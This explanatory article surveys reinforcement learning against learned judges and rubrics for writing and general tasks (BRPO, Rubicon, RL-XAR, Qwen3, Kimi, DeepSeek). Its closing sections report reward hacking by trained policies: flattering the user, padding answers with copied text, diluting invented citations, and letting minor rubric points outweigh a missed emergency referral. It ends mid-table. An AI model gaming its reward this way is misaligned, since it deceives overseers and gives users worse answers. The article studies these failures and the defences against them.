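A judge that gives 7.5 to the right text and 7 to the other receives a reward of only 0.25, so training encourages it to score the two further apart. The researchers had to stop this training early because their system skips any pair that the judge gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, and late in the run it was skipping more than 95 per cent of them.

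To train the policy, they replaced GRPO with an algorithm they call Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, or BRPO. The policy writes 16 texts for a prompt, and a program picks one of them at random as the reference. The judge compares every text with the reference, and the result is the advantage:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

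If the judge votes more than once, a text has to win every vote to get +1. Unlike StepFun's fixed reference, a BRPO reference improves along with the policy, because the policy has just written it. BRPO also needs only about 16 judgments per prompt, compared with 120 for judging every pair.

BRPO does not subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation. One random text should beat another about half the time, so the advantages already average out close to zero (slightly below it, because ties and split votes count as losses). A bad draw can still upset the balance. If the reference happens to be the best of the 16 texts, all 16 get −1 and the policy learns nothing about which were better. The program therefore drops a prompt when

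$$\frac{\big|\sum_i A_i\big|}{16} > 0.6,$$

which means that it keeps the prompt only if between 4 and 12 texts beat the reference. With a judge that ranked the texts perfectly consistently, 7 of the 16 possible references would fail this test, so the safeguard could waste up to 44 per cent of the prompts.

Jia and colleagues produced Writing-Zero by applying the method to the base model, and Writing-R1 by applying it to a model they had already fine-tuned. For comparison, they also trained both starting models with their scalar judge and GRPO.

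| Training | WritingBench | Alibaba's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar judge and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, generative judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar judge and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, generative judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The model with the highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark, produced answers that had degenerated into largely unreadable text. The second column is more believable. It comes from a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on human annotations of responses to the same 211 requests. The scalar-trained base model also added needless explanation, such as praise for how well the text met the request. This made up 22 per cent of its average response, compared with under 5 per cent for Writing-Zero.

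Alibaba's scalar judge was more accurate on labelled pairs, but the policies trained with it were worse, at least by the second column. This fits the earlier finding that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's value in training. But the comparison also changes the algorithm, which may matter a good deal. In a GRPO group of 16, a single text with an extremely high score can get an advantage of almost 4, while BRPO never gives more than 1. Jia and colleagues do not report a run with the scalar judge and BRPO, which would have separated the two effects.

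### Ten thousand rubrics for style

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group describe a different method, Rubicon, which uses a bank of over 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. They created the rubrics first and then looked for prompts to match. They trained on about 5,000 examples from a collection of more than 900,000, keeping only prompts on which the model scored neither very well nor very badly before this training.

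Each rubric has several dimensions with their own scores and weights. Rubicon adds rules to the usual weighted sum. Failure on a critical dimension can cancel the whole reward. Once an answer does well on one dimension, further improvement there adds less to the reward, so the policy gains more by improving on the others.

Training on every type of task at once did not work well. Training only with rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered scores on two tests of instruction following, IFEval and Collie, by about 6 points each. Training only with rubrics for instruction following lowered scores on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. Huang and colleagues call this the seesaw effect, and they responded by training on instruction following first and creative tasks afterwards.

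In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit individual criteria. Huang and colleagues examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into patterns and wrote a new rubric that sets the reward to zero if the model praises the user's question or its own answer. They credit this rubric with stopping sudden jumps in reward that had made longer training useless. However, the check for flattery covers only the first sentence, so it would miss a compliment in the second.

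The trained model, Rubicon-preview, gained an average of 5.2 points over its starting point, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on seven benchmarks. The largest gain by far, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. On the two benchmarks that require the model to write, it gained 4.1 and 4.5 points. The 4.5-point gain was on WritingBench, where Alibaba's unreadable model got the top score.

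In an outside test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also found gains on open-ended benchmarks, most clearly on a newer version of Arena-Hard. But scores fell on IFEval and another test of instruction following, so training in two stages had not removed the trade-off between the two kinds of task.

The published examples raise more doubt than the scores do. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style with short sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. To show its effect, Huang and colleagues print the trained model's answer to a question about when it has felt most alive. The answer describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. It includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache" and a mountain that becomes "a companion in the act of becoming". Many readers would recognise this as the style the rubric was supposed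 to prevent. The untrained model had said more plainly, and truthfully, that it has no such experiences.

Huang and colleagues say that they also collected human feedback on a large scale and that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect it. That feedback would be the best evidence about Rubicon, but their main results do not include it.

### Fitting the rubrics to expert writing

Meta's researchers tried to correct the judges' taste before training on it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), works as a loop:

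1. Collect passages by experts, and have a model write an alternative to each.
2. Have a model write rubrics for the passages and grade both versions.
3. Revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher.
4. Train the policy against the resulting rubrics, then repeat with the improved policy's texts.

Meta gets its labels with almost no effort by assuming that the expert's passage is always the better one, whereas Lv and colleagues collected thousands of expert comparisons.

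In a first trial with 52 sections, seven rounds of rubric revision moved the experts' average lead from −4.2 to +2.76 on only five papers held back for validation. The change shows that instructions can steer a judge away from machine prose. But a revision counts as an improvement whenever the expert scores higher, whatever the reason, so a rubric could succeed by rewarding some harmless mark of human authorship. Repeating the loop offers some protection, because such a mark no longer distinguishes the experts' text from the policy's once the policy has copied it.

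Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model gave the rewards and GPT-5.6 graded the results. On a scale where the human originals score 10, the best version reached 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. For stories, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the best frontier model in the test at 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes this weaker result partly to the Qwen judge.

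Using GPT-5.6 for the final grades means that the policy was not tested by the judge that trained it. The rubrics still came from Meta's own method, and the researchers themselves warn that these may favour their model. Jason Weston, one of them, nevertheless announced the work with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem". ("Slop" is a common name for this kind of machine prose. *Antislop* uses it more narrowly, for overused word patterns, which a program can find by comparing a model's output with human text.)

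### What human readers preferred

By far the largest set of writing comparisons comes from DeepSeek, but nobody outside the company can tell whether people made the comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the company's newer model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday and professional writing in Chinese, such as reports, emails and speeches. DeepSeek's model won 62.7 per cent of 3,170 comparisons and lost 34.1 per cent. On 2,837 creative writing prompts, it won 60.0 per cent on following instructions and 77.5 per cent on quality. On 196 especially demanding prompts, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 102 to 90, a gap that chance could easily explain.

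DeepSeek describes these only as internal evaluations, but the number of ties is a small clue to how they were judged. In Alibaba's human tests, 64 and 72 per cent of the comparisons were ties, while DeepSeek records ties in 0.2 per cent of its comparisons of creative quality. A model may have done DeepSeek's judging, people may have had to pick a winner, or the two systems DeepSeek compared may differ more than Alibaba's did.

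DeepSeek does say that people judged another test, without knowing which model had written each response. The test had 30 professional tasks in Chinese, including analysis, drafting and editing. V4 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 63 per cent of them, though it was slightly worse at following instructions and weaker at condensing long material. This is useful evidence about V4 as a product but little evidence about learned judges, because the two models also differ in nearly everything else.

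Comparisons between versions of one model are more informative, and a few of them used human readers:

| Trained model | Compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | The fine-tuned model it started from | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| Writing-R1 | The same starting model, trained with the scalar judge | 28 | 120 | 18 |
| Meta's writer, paper sections | Untrained Qwen | 16 | – | 2 |
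| Meta's writer, stories | Untrained Qwen | 19 | – | 1 |

Trained models do better in every comparison with an untrained or merely fine-tuned starting model. Annotators who judged stories from Rubric Curriculum RL also preferred the trained model, in a much larger sample. Training against a learned judge can therefore make a model write in a way that people prefer.

The case for Alibaba's generative judge over its scalar one is weaker. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would still occur nearly one time in five. Readers compared only the models that had started from fine-tuning, where the scalar judge had done no serious harm. In the other run, training with the scalar judge produced clearly unreadable output, but that is better evidence of how badly scalar training can fail than of how well models trained by each method write when both work.

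Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also used human raters in their study of a judge with only 150 million parameters. The judge learned from quality ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and compares each answer with a reference text. People preferred answers from models trained with this judge to answers from models rewarded for overlapping with the reference's wording. The overlap-trained models were easy to beat, since GPT-4 rated them worse than before training. In one example, though, the judge avoided an error that an ordinary reward model made. Asked for a 66-word appeal to save a television series, one model wrote 688 words and another wrote 58. The ordinary reward model scored the long answer higher, while the small judge scored the short one higher, as the human rating did.

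Meta's result rests on 38 human judgments, but its main weakness is that the researchers made 18 of them by rating sections of their own papers. Those 18 split 16 to 2, which would happen by chance less than once in 700 tries, so the small number is a lesser problem. The researchers knew the material better than anyone, but they also knew what kind of writing they had trained the model to produce, and blinding the test could not remove that knowledge. The trained model was also compared with a weak one, untrained Qwen, which according to Novaknown often turned an introduction into a miniature version of the whole paper.

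None of these readers compared the trained writer with GPT-5.6 or with the experts' original sections, so neither the score of 9.60 out of 10 nor Weston's claim has been checked against human judgment. Testing the claim would be inexpensive. Researchers in the same field who had no part in either section could read the original and the machine-written one, then say which they would rather read.

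## Which reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1 train against learned judges?

Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained against learned judges, according to their developers, which are Chinese companies that release model weights and technical reports. Between R1 and V4, the typical judge changed from a scalar reward model to a language model that grades an answer against a rubric, and the use of judges expanded from the last few hundred steps of training to much more of it. It is less clear how much the judges improve the finished models, because the companies publish scores for whole training stages and don't separate out the judges' effect.

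### Qwen3: three kinds of reward in one stage

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its two largest Qwen3 models in four stages after pretraining and used learned judges in the last, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The first two stages taught long reasoning and used only questions with checkable answers. The team used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to help screen out other prompts, including requests for general text. The third stage fine-tuned the models to answer either with or without reasoning. In the fourth, the team ran reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task, each with its own scoring criteria.

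| Reward | What produces it | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program | Explicit instructions and required formats |
| Judge with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores the response against the reference | Questions with a known answer that can take many forms |
| Judge without a reference answer | A scalar model trained on human preference data | Open-ended requests, where the aim is a helpful and engaging reply |

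The team values rules because it thinks their precision prevents reward hacking. But rules also reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A program that checks for "14:30" may reject "half past two", while a model given the reference answer will probably accept it.

DeepSeek used R1's reference-based judge only to filter training examples. The Qwen team used one as a reward during reinforcement learning, which gives the policy repeated chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. People supplied Qwen's preference labels, while DeepSeek-V3 supplied R1's.

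The six smaller Qwen3 models learned by distillation rather than through the four stages. They first trained on the larger models' answers, then wrote their own answers and learned to match a larger model's token probabilities on them. So they could pick up a style that a judge had rewarded without training against that judge. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, this second kind of distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6 per cent. The test used only mathematics and code, so it doesn't show how well a style passes from one model to another.

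### Kimi K2: the policy as its own critic

In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI describes a model with about a trillion parameters that served as its own judge during training. The first K2 answers without extended thinking, so it was not a reasoning model in R1's sense, but Moonshot's later reasoning models build on its reward design.

For creative writing, open-ended questions and similar tasks, the training works as follows:

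1. Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on public and in-house preference data, so that it starts out as a competent critic.
2. K2 writes several responses to a general prompt.
3. K2, acting as critic, compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. Meanwhile, K2 also answers prompts that a program can check, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

Three core rubrics for general prompts cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the question itself. Two more, meant to stop reward hacking, prohibit responses from opening with a compliment or explaining why they are good. Ant Group's researchers had to write a similar rule for Rubicon, which suggests that policies readily learn to praise their own responses. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics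 can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own judgment of the answers.

The fourth step is meant to keep the critic accurate as the policy changes. The critic keeps receiving new answers, but new labels come only from checkable tasks. Moonshot argues that training on these labels also improves the critic's judgments of subjective work.

That may be partly true. A critic that gets better at spotting a false step in a calculation may also get better at spotting a contradiction in an essay. The improvement may not extend to taste, since the judges that Alibaba's researchers tested did far better on RewardBench than on creative writing. In its account of the method, Moonshot does not compare a critic with these updates to one without them.

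Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they penalise disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation when the user asks for one. A cautious answer, which the rubrics mark down, could be better for a user who asks about chest pain.

K2's training used at least three other model judges:

- For complex instructions, a program checks requirements such as length and a model judges the rest. A separate check looks for responses that claim to have followed an instruction without doing so.
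- A judge trained for the purpose reads responses sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that nothing in the context supports.
- For safety, a judge decides with a task-specific rubric whether an adversarial prompt got past the model's safeguards.

Moonshot also capped response length by type of task and penalised responses that exceeded the cap. This limits how much the model can gain from a judge's bias towards long answers. Moonshot added a second training objective on hand-picked examples to stop the model from forgetting earlier skills.

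On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. As with R1's ranking, this does not measure how much the learned judge contributed.

### Kimi K2.5: judges on top of checkers

Moonshot's later models include K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, and K2.5, which also handles images and video. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot still uses rules to set the reward for tasks with a verifiable solution, and generative reward models to score general tasks. It now also uses these judges to supplement the verified reward on tasks that already have a checker. It applies them to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, as well as to chat.

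Moonshot's judges score helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail, strict instruction following and the visual quality of what the agent makes, using graded scores instead of a pass or fail. If a coding agent builds the same web page eight times and all eight versions pass the tests, a judge can still give a higher score to the version with a readable layout.

A learned judge in this role works alongside the automatic checker. The checker limits the damage a bad judge can do, provided that failing the tests lowers the reward by more than a good layout can raise it. Moonshot does not describe how it weights the two rewards. It does use several alternative rubrics suited to different contexts, so that the policy cannot fit itself to a single set of preferences.

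K2.5 may or may not use K2's policy-as-critic design. Moonshot presents K2.5's judges as an extension of K2's self-critique, but it does not specify whether K2.5 judges its own answers or whether results on checkable tasks still update the judge. For synthetic visual puzzles, the original K2 verifies the answers rather than K2.5. Moonshot has since released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) lists "general" first among its areas for reinforcement learning.

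### DeepSeek-V3.2: a rubric for every general prompt

DeepSeek kept preference rewards out of R1's training until the last 400 steps, but it had dropped this separation by December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and general requests and ran for thousands of steps.

Before this stage, DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, programming and search. It also covered writing and general questions. The specialist models generated training data for the final model. A model trained on that data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and the mixed stage eliminated this difference.

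In the mixed stage, rules score reasoning and agent tasks, with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. A generative reward model scores general tasks, using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek does not specify who or what writes the rubrics, or how it trained the reward model.

DeepSeek says it merged the stages to prevent forgetting, because a model that trains on mathematics first and conversation later tends to lose some of its mathematical ability. Mixing may also help with the problem that cut R1's last stage short, when its programming score fell as its reward from the helpfulness model rose. Every batch can include programming tasks with an automatic checker, so a policy that gets worse at programming while raising its score from the judge loses reward on those tasks. DeepSeek does not make this argument, and mixing would not stop a policy from exploiting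 the judge on general requests without getting worse at programming.

DeepSeek combines both kinds of reward when training for search. In most of the data it describes, one agent writes questions about obscure subjects, others attempt them, and another with search tools verifies the answers. The reward on these questions depends on factual correctness, which is a poor measure of whether a user would find the reply useful. DeepSeek therefore added requests from its existing helpfulness data where search makes a measurable difference, wrote rubrics for several aspects of quality, and had a generative reward model apply them.

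Elsewhere, DeepSeek did the opposite and turned tasks that seem to need a judge into ones that a program can check. Its holiday-planning task fixes the dates, bans repeated restaurants and ties the meal budget to the price of the hotel, so a program can check whether a plan meets every condition, though not whether the holiday would be enjoyable. DeepSeek created 4,417 tasks like this, each with its own checking code.

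DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data, without the general tasks and their judge. It also relaxed the length penalty and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs, which R1's training had left out. Any difference between the variant and DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore come from these changes rather than from removing the general tasks and their judge.

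### DeepSeek-V4: one network in both roles

DeepSeek changed the judge again for V4 and stopped using scalar reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. For tasks that are hard to verify, it prepares prompts with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the network to answer and to judge at the same time.

Using the policy as its own judge has some practical advantages. V4's largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a separate judge as large as the policy, like R1's helpfulness model, would need a lot of extra compute. A judge that shares the policy's weights can also use any reasoning ability the policy gains during training. DeepSeek says this sharing makes the scores very robust and that the method needs only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations", but it gives no figures for either claim and does not explain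 what reward trains the model to judge.

The missing reward matters because a judge that trains with the policy can drift with it. Motwani and colleagues avoided this by keeping their judge frozen. If V4's policy comes to favour a certain kind of empty phrase, the same weights determine whether that phrase gets a high score. The human annotations are the obvious safeguard against this drift, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how many there are or how often training uses them.

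V4 also has no final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek again trains specialists, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO, but it then combines them by distillation. The final model writes an answer, and training compares its probability for every possible next token with that of a specialist. With $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ and weights $w_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

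The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the final model gives two words a probability of 50 per cent each. The divergence at that point is 0.09 if the specialist gives them 70 and 30 per cent, and 0.83 if it gives them 95 and 5 per cent. Training therefore discourages most strongly the words that the specialist would almost never choose.

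More than ten specialists teach the final model in this way. DeepSeek thinks the method avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning, which it had recommended for V3.2 as a way to avoid forgetting.

During distillation, the specialists' probabilities replace the reward, so no judge scores the final model's answers. The final model therefore can't discover new ways to fool a judge at this stage, but it can copy those the specialists already learned. If a specialist learned to pad its answers because a rubric rewarded padding, the final model will learn to pad too.

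### From R1 to V4

The table lists the disclosed designs in rough order of publication. A dash means that the developer's description of the judge omits that detail.

| Model | Year | Tasks given to a learned judge | Type of judge | Source of its labels | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | General requests and safety | Two scalar models | DeepSeek-V3's verdicts; safe and unsafe labels | Used only for the last 400 steps |
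| Qwen3 | 2025 | Open-ended requests; questions with a reference answer | Scalar model; general model with a reference | Human preferences; reference answers | Rules where possible |
| Kimi K2 (not a reasoning model) | 2025 | Writing, open questions, factual support, some instructions | Mainly the policy itself, comparing pairs against rubrics | Public and in-house preferences; results on checkable tasks | Ban on self-praise; check for false claims of compliance |
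| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | General tasks and part of search | Generative, with a rubric for each prompt | – | – |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Preference tasks | Generative, comparing with a fixed response | Preference pairs | Length penalty; check on the judge's reasoning |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | General tasks; quality of agents' work | Generative, with rubrics | – | Several rubrics for different contexts |
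| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Tasks that are hard to verify | The policy itself, with rubrics | A small set of human annotations | – |

Developers have moved towards judges that write out an assessment. The scalar models all date from the first half of the period, and DeepSeek, which relied on two of them for R1, has dropped them. Companies made this choice partly for accuracy and partly for control. To stop a scalar model from rewarding flattery, a developer has to collect new preference pairs and retrain it, whereas Moonshot could add a sentence to a rubric.

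It is impossible to tell whether the total amount of human labelling work has fallen since R1, because none of the companies reports the hours or the number of people involved. DeepSeek contrasts V4's small set of annotations with scalar reward models, which it says need extensive human annotation. That is a fair description of the usual method and of Qwen3's scalar model, but DeepSeek had already largely replaced people as judges of helpfulness when it trained R1. Since then, people have expressed some of their preferences by writing criteria, as Moonshot's data team did, and they may need to compare fewer pairs of answers.

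Figures for the share of training that uses learned judges are also scarce. General requests appeared in less than a quarter of the steps in R1's last training stage. For V3.2, DeepSeek lists 85,267 agent tasks, of which 50,275 involve search, but does not say how many a judge scored or how many general tasks there were.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of training tasks. In the main reinforcement learning run it describes, coding makes up 68 per cent of the tasks, aesthetic design 13, general tool use 12, cyber security 4 and context following 3. There is no separate category for essays or advice. Aesthetic design most obviously needs a learned judge, and it is the largest category that plausibly does. Each step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, of which roughly 3,300 are for design. At least one developer was therefore still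 using large-scale reinforcement learning mostly for code in late 2026.

### Does the judge make a difference?

A training report can establish that a judge was present. To show that it mattered, a developer would have to repeat the same stage without the judge and compare the two models. The closest published evidence for a large reasoning model is a set of scores that the Qwen team gives for Qwen3-32B before and after its general reinforcement learning stage. These are the results with reasoning switched on, except that the test of mode switching covers both modes:

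| Test | Before | After | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (in-house) | 70.4 | 85.5 | 51% |
| Switching between modes (in-house) | 88.7 | 98.9 | 90% |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 64.6 | 73.0 | 24% |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 78.4 | 85.0 | 31% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 89.4 | 93.8 | 42% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.9 | 81.4 | – |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.2 | 65.7 | – |

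The biggest gains in points are on tool calls and on switching reasoning on and off when the user asks. Both depend largely on correct format, which a rule can reward. Arena-Hard, the benchmark closest to what the scalar preference model was for, rose by only 4.4 points. That gain looks better relative to the little room left for improvement, but still no larger than the gains that rules could explain.

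Qwen3-32B already scored 86.8 on Arena-Hard after the reasoning stage, before any reinforcement learning on general tasks. DeepSeek's Dev2 scored 73.2 at the comparable point in R1's training. Qwen3 therefore had most of its ability on ordinary requests before the preference model came into use. The learned judges added at most 4.4 points on this benchmark, unless the other rewards in the last stage lowered the score. Another model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, and the Qwen team published no before-and-after scores for the quality of creative writing.

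Mathematics and programming scores fell slightly. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the trade-off. The judges cannot be the whole cause, because both scores had already started to fall in the previous fine-tuning stage, when AIME dropped from 83.8 to 81.9.

How hard a judge's scores push the policy also depends on a detail of the algorithm. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the advantage is

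$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

which leaves out the division by the standard deviation in the original GRPO. Moonshot also subtracts the mean without dividing, in both K2 and K2.5. This removes the distortion in which a judge's tiny scoring errors lead to full-sized updates. It also means that the spread of the scores now sets the strength of the training signal.

In the first section's invented example, a checker scored four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1, and a judge scored them 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59. Without the division, the checker's advantages are all 0.5 in size, while the judge's largest is 0.015, about 33 times smaller. A judge whose scores are this close together could be used for thousands of steps in a mixed run and hardly affect the policy. A rubric helps because an answer that meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.4 more than one that meets four. Ranking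 answers in pairs, as K2's critic does, can also produce a wide spread, depending on how the rankings are converted into rewards. DeepSeek does not report the spread of its judge's scores, so how much the judge affected V3.2's training is unknown.

Smaller research projects have run the missing comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues' policy did much better on HealthBench when its judge had a rubric, and Shao and colleagues' rubrics for DR Tulu beat random rewards. A good judge therefore probably matters at larger scale too, although a model that already scores near 90 on general requests has less to gain. Developers of a production model could run the same random-reward control by keeping the prompts and the number of steps, replacing the judge's scores on general tasks with random numbers, and having people compare the two models' answers.

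## How do models exploit learned judges, and which defences work?

A policy can exploit a learned judge when the judge gives an answer credit for a criterion it does not meet, or when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the criteria leave out something that matters. A more accurate judge helps with misapplied criteria but not with missing ones. Experiments in 2026 found both failures in the same training runs, and no defence that researchers have tested removes both.

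### When the judge misapplies a criterion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the data company Scale AI measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger open model from OpenAI, in the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served only as a check. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both domains.

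To find misapplied criteria, the researchers gave the panel the same answers and rubrics that the training judge had seen. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N \, J}{\sum w \, N}$$

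Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

| Training judge | Medicine (per cent) | Science (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39 to 65 | Rises from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

These rates are hard to interpret because a judge that marks inconsistently will newly credit some criteria by accident, and such accidents make up a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving. But accidents alone would not raise the total reward. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off, so the policy was evidently learning to earn credit it did not deserve. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B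 as judge improved until the end of training.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36 per cent, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted too loose a match, such as a related concept. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers could split up the compound criteria, though that would also give the policy more small items to earn credit for.

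### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The panel had the same members both times, so their skill at applying criteria cannot explain the reversal.

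On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. This is unsurprising, because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something and only 9 per cent for avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training went on, answers got longer and contained more false claims.

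No people compared these answers, so the verdict the panel gave without the rubric could be wrong. However, the best-known bias of model judges, a preference for longer answers, would not explain it, because the panel preferred the shorter ones.

The result also casts some doubt on the large HealthBench gains from RubricHub's rubrics. HealthBench gives 76 per cent of its weight to content an answer should include, so a policy that has learned to include more will score well even if its answers are worse overall.

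A reward can also check one narrow property well but leave too much out. Some systems answer questions from retrieved documents and earn a reward for faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. Suppose the documents support three of an answer's five sentences, for a score of 0.6. If the policy adds five sentences copied from the documents, the score rises to 0.8, although the two unsupported claims remain. The checker's judgments are still correct, because the documents do support every copied sentence.

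*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that trained policies exploit this. Penalties for copying only moved them to other shortcuts. Giving credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself worked better. It cut the error rate by a median of 38 per cent according to an independent judge, and human annotators confirmed the drop.

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a policy exploited a ratio-based reward in a similar way, diluting its invented citations instead of removing them. The reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

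### How minor points outweigh a serious error

A rubric that includes the criterion that matters can still fail if points from other criteria can make up for missing it. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor items. A response that doesn't mention an ambulance can still score 10 out of 15.

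The 2026 paper *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes "protocol-level" rubrics, which sort the criteria into a few groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. In this invented example, the urgency group contains the ambulance and two minor items (7 points), and the assessment and aftercare groups contain four minor items each.

| Answer | Points added up | Points by group |
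|---|---|---|
| A: everything on urgency, nothing else | 7/15 = 0.47 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| B: no ambulance, nine minor items | 9/15 = 0.60 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| C: no ambulance, all ten minor items | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

Simple addition ranks B above A, although B could lead to the patient's death. Grouping corrects this because B leaves out the ambulance and one aftercare item, so it loses the points for both groups. But C still ranks above A because the groups' points are added together.

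Grouping also changes what the policy gains by working on one criterion. Let $p_j$ be the chance that an answer meets criterion $j$, and assume these chances are independent. Under simple addition, making criterion $i$ certain instead of impossible raises the expected reward by its share of the weight, $w_i / \sum w$. Under grouping, the increase is

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum w} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

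where $W_k$ is the weight of the whole group $k$. For an aftercare item in the example, simple addition gives 0.067. Grouping gives 0.033 if the policy meets each of the other three items half the time, and 0.19 if it meets each of them 90 per cent of the time. The policy therefore gains little from scattered easy items and a lot from finishing a group.

Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, which names a fault such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault gets none of the group's points, whatever else it contains.

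*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B with RubricHub's medical prompts. It measured coverage as the HealthBench score on each prompt's own criteria. For appropriateness, it used the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave no training rewards, graded both.

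| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
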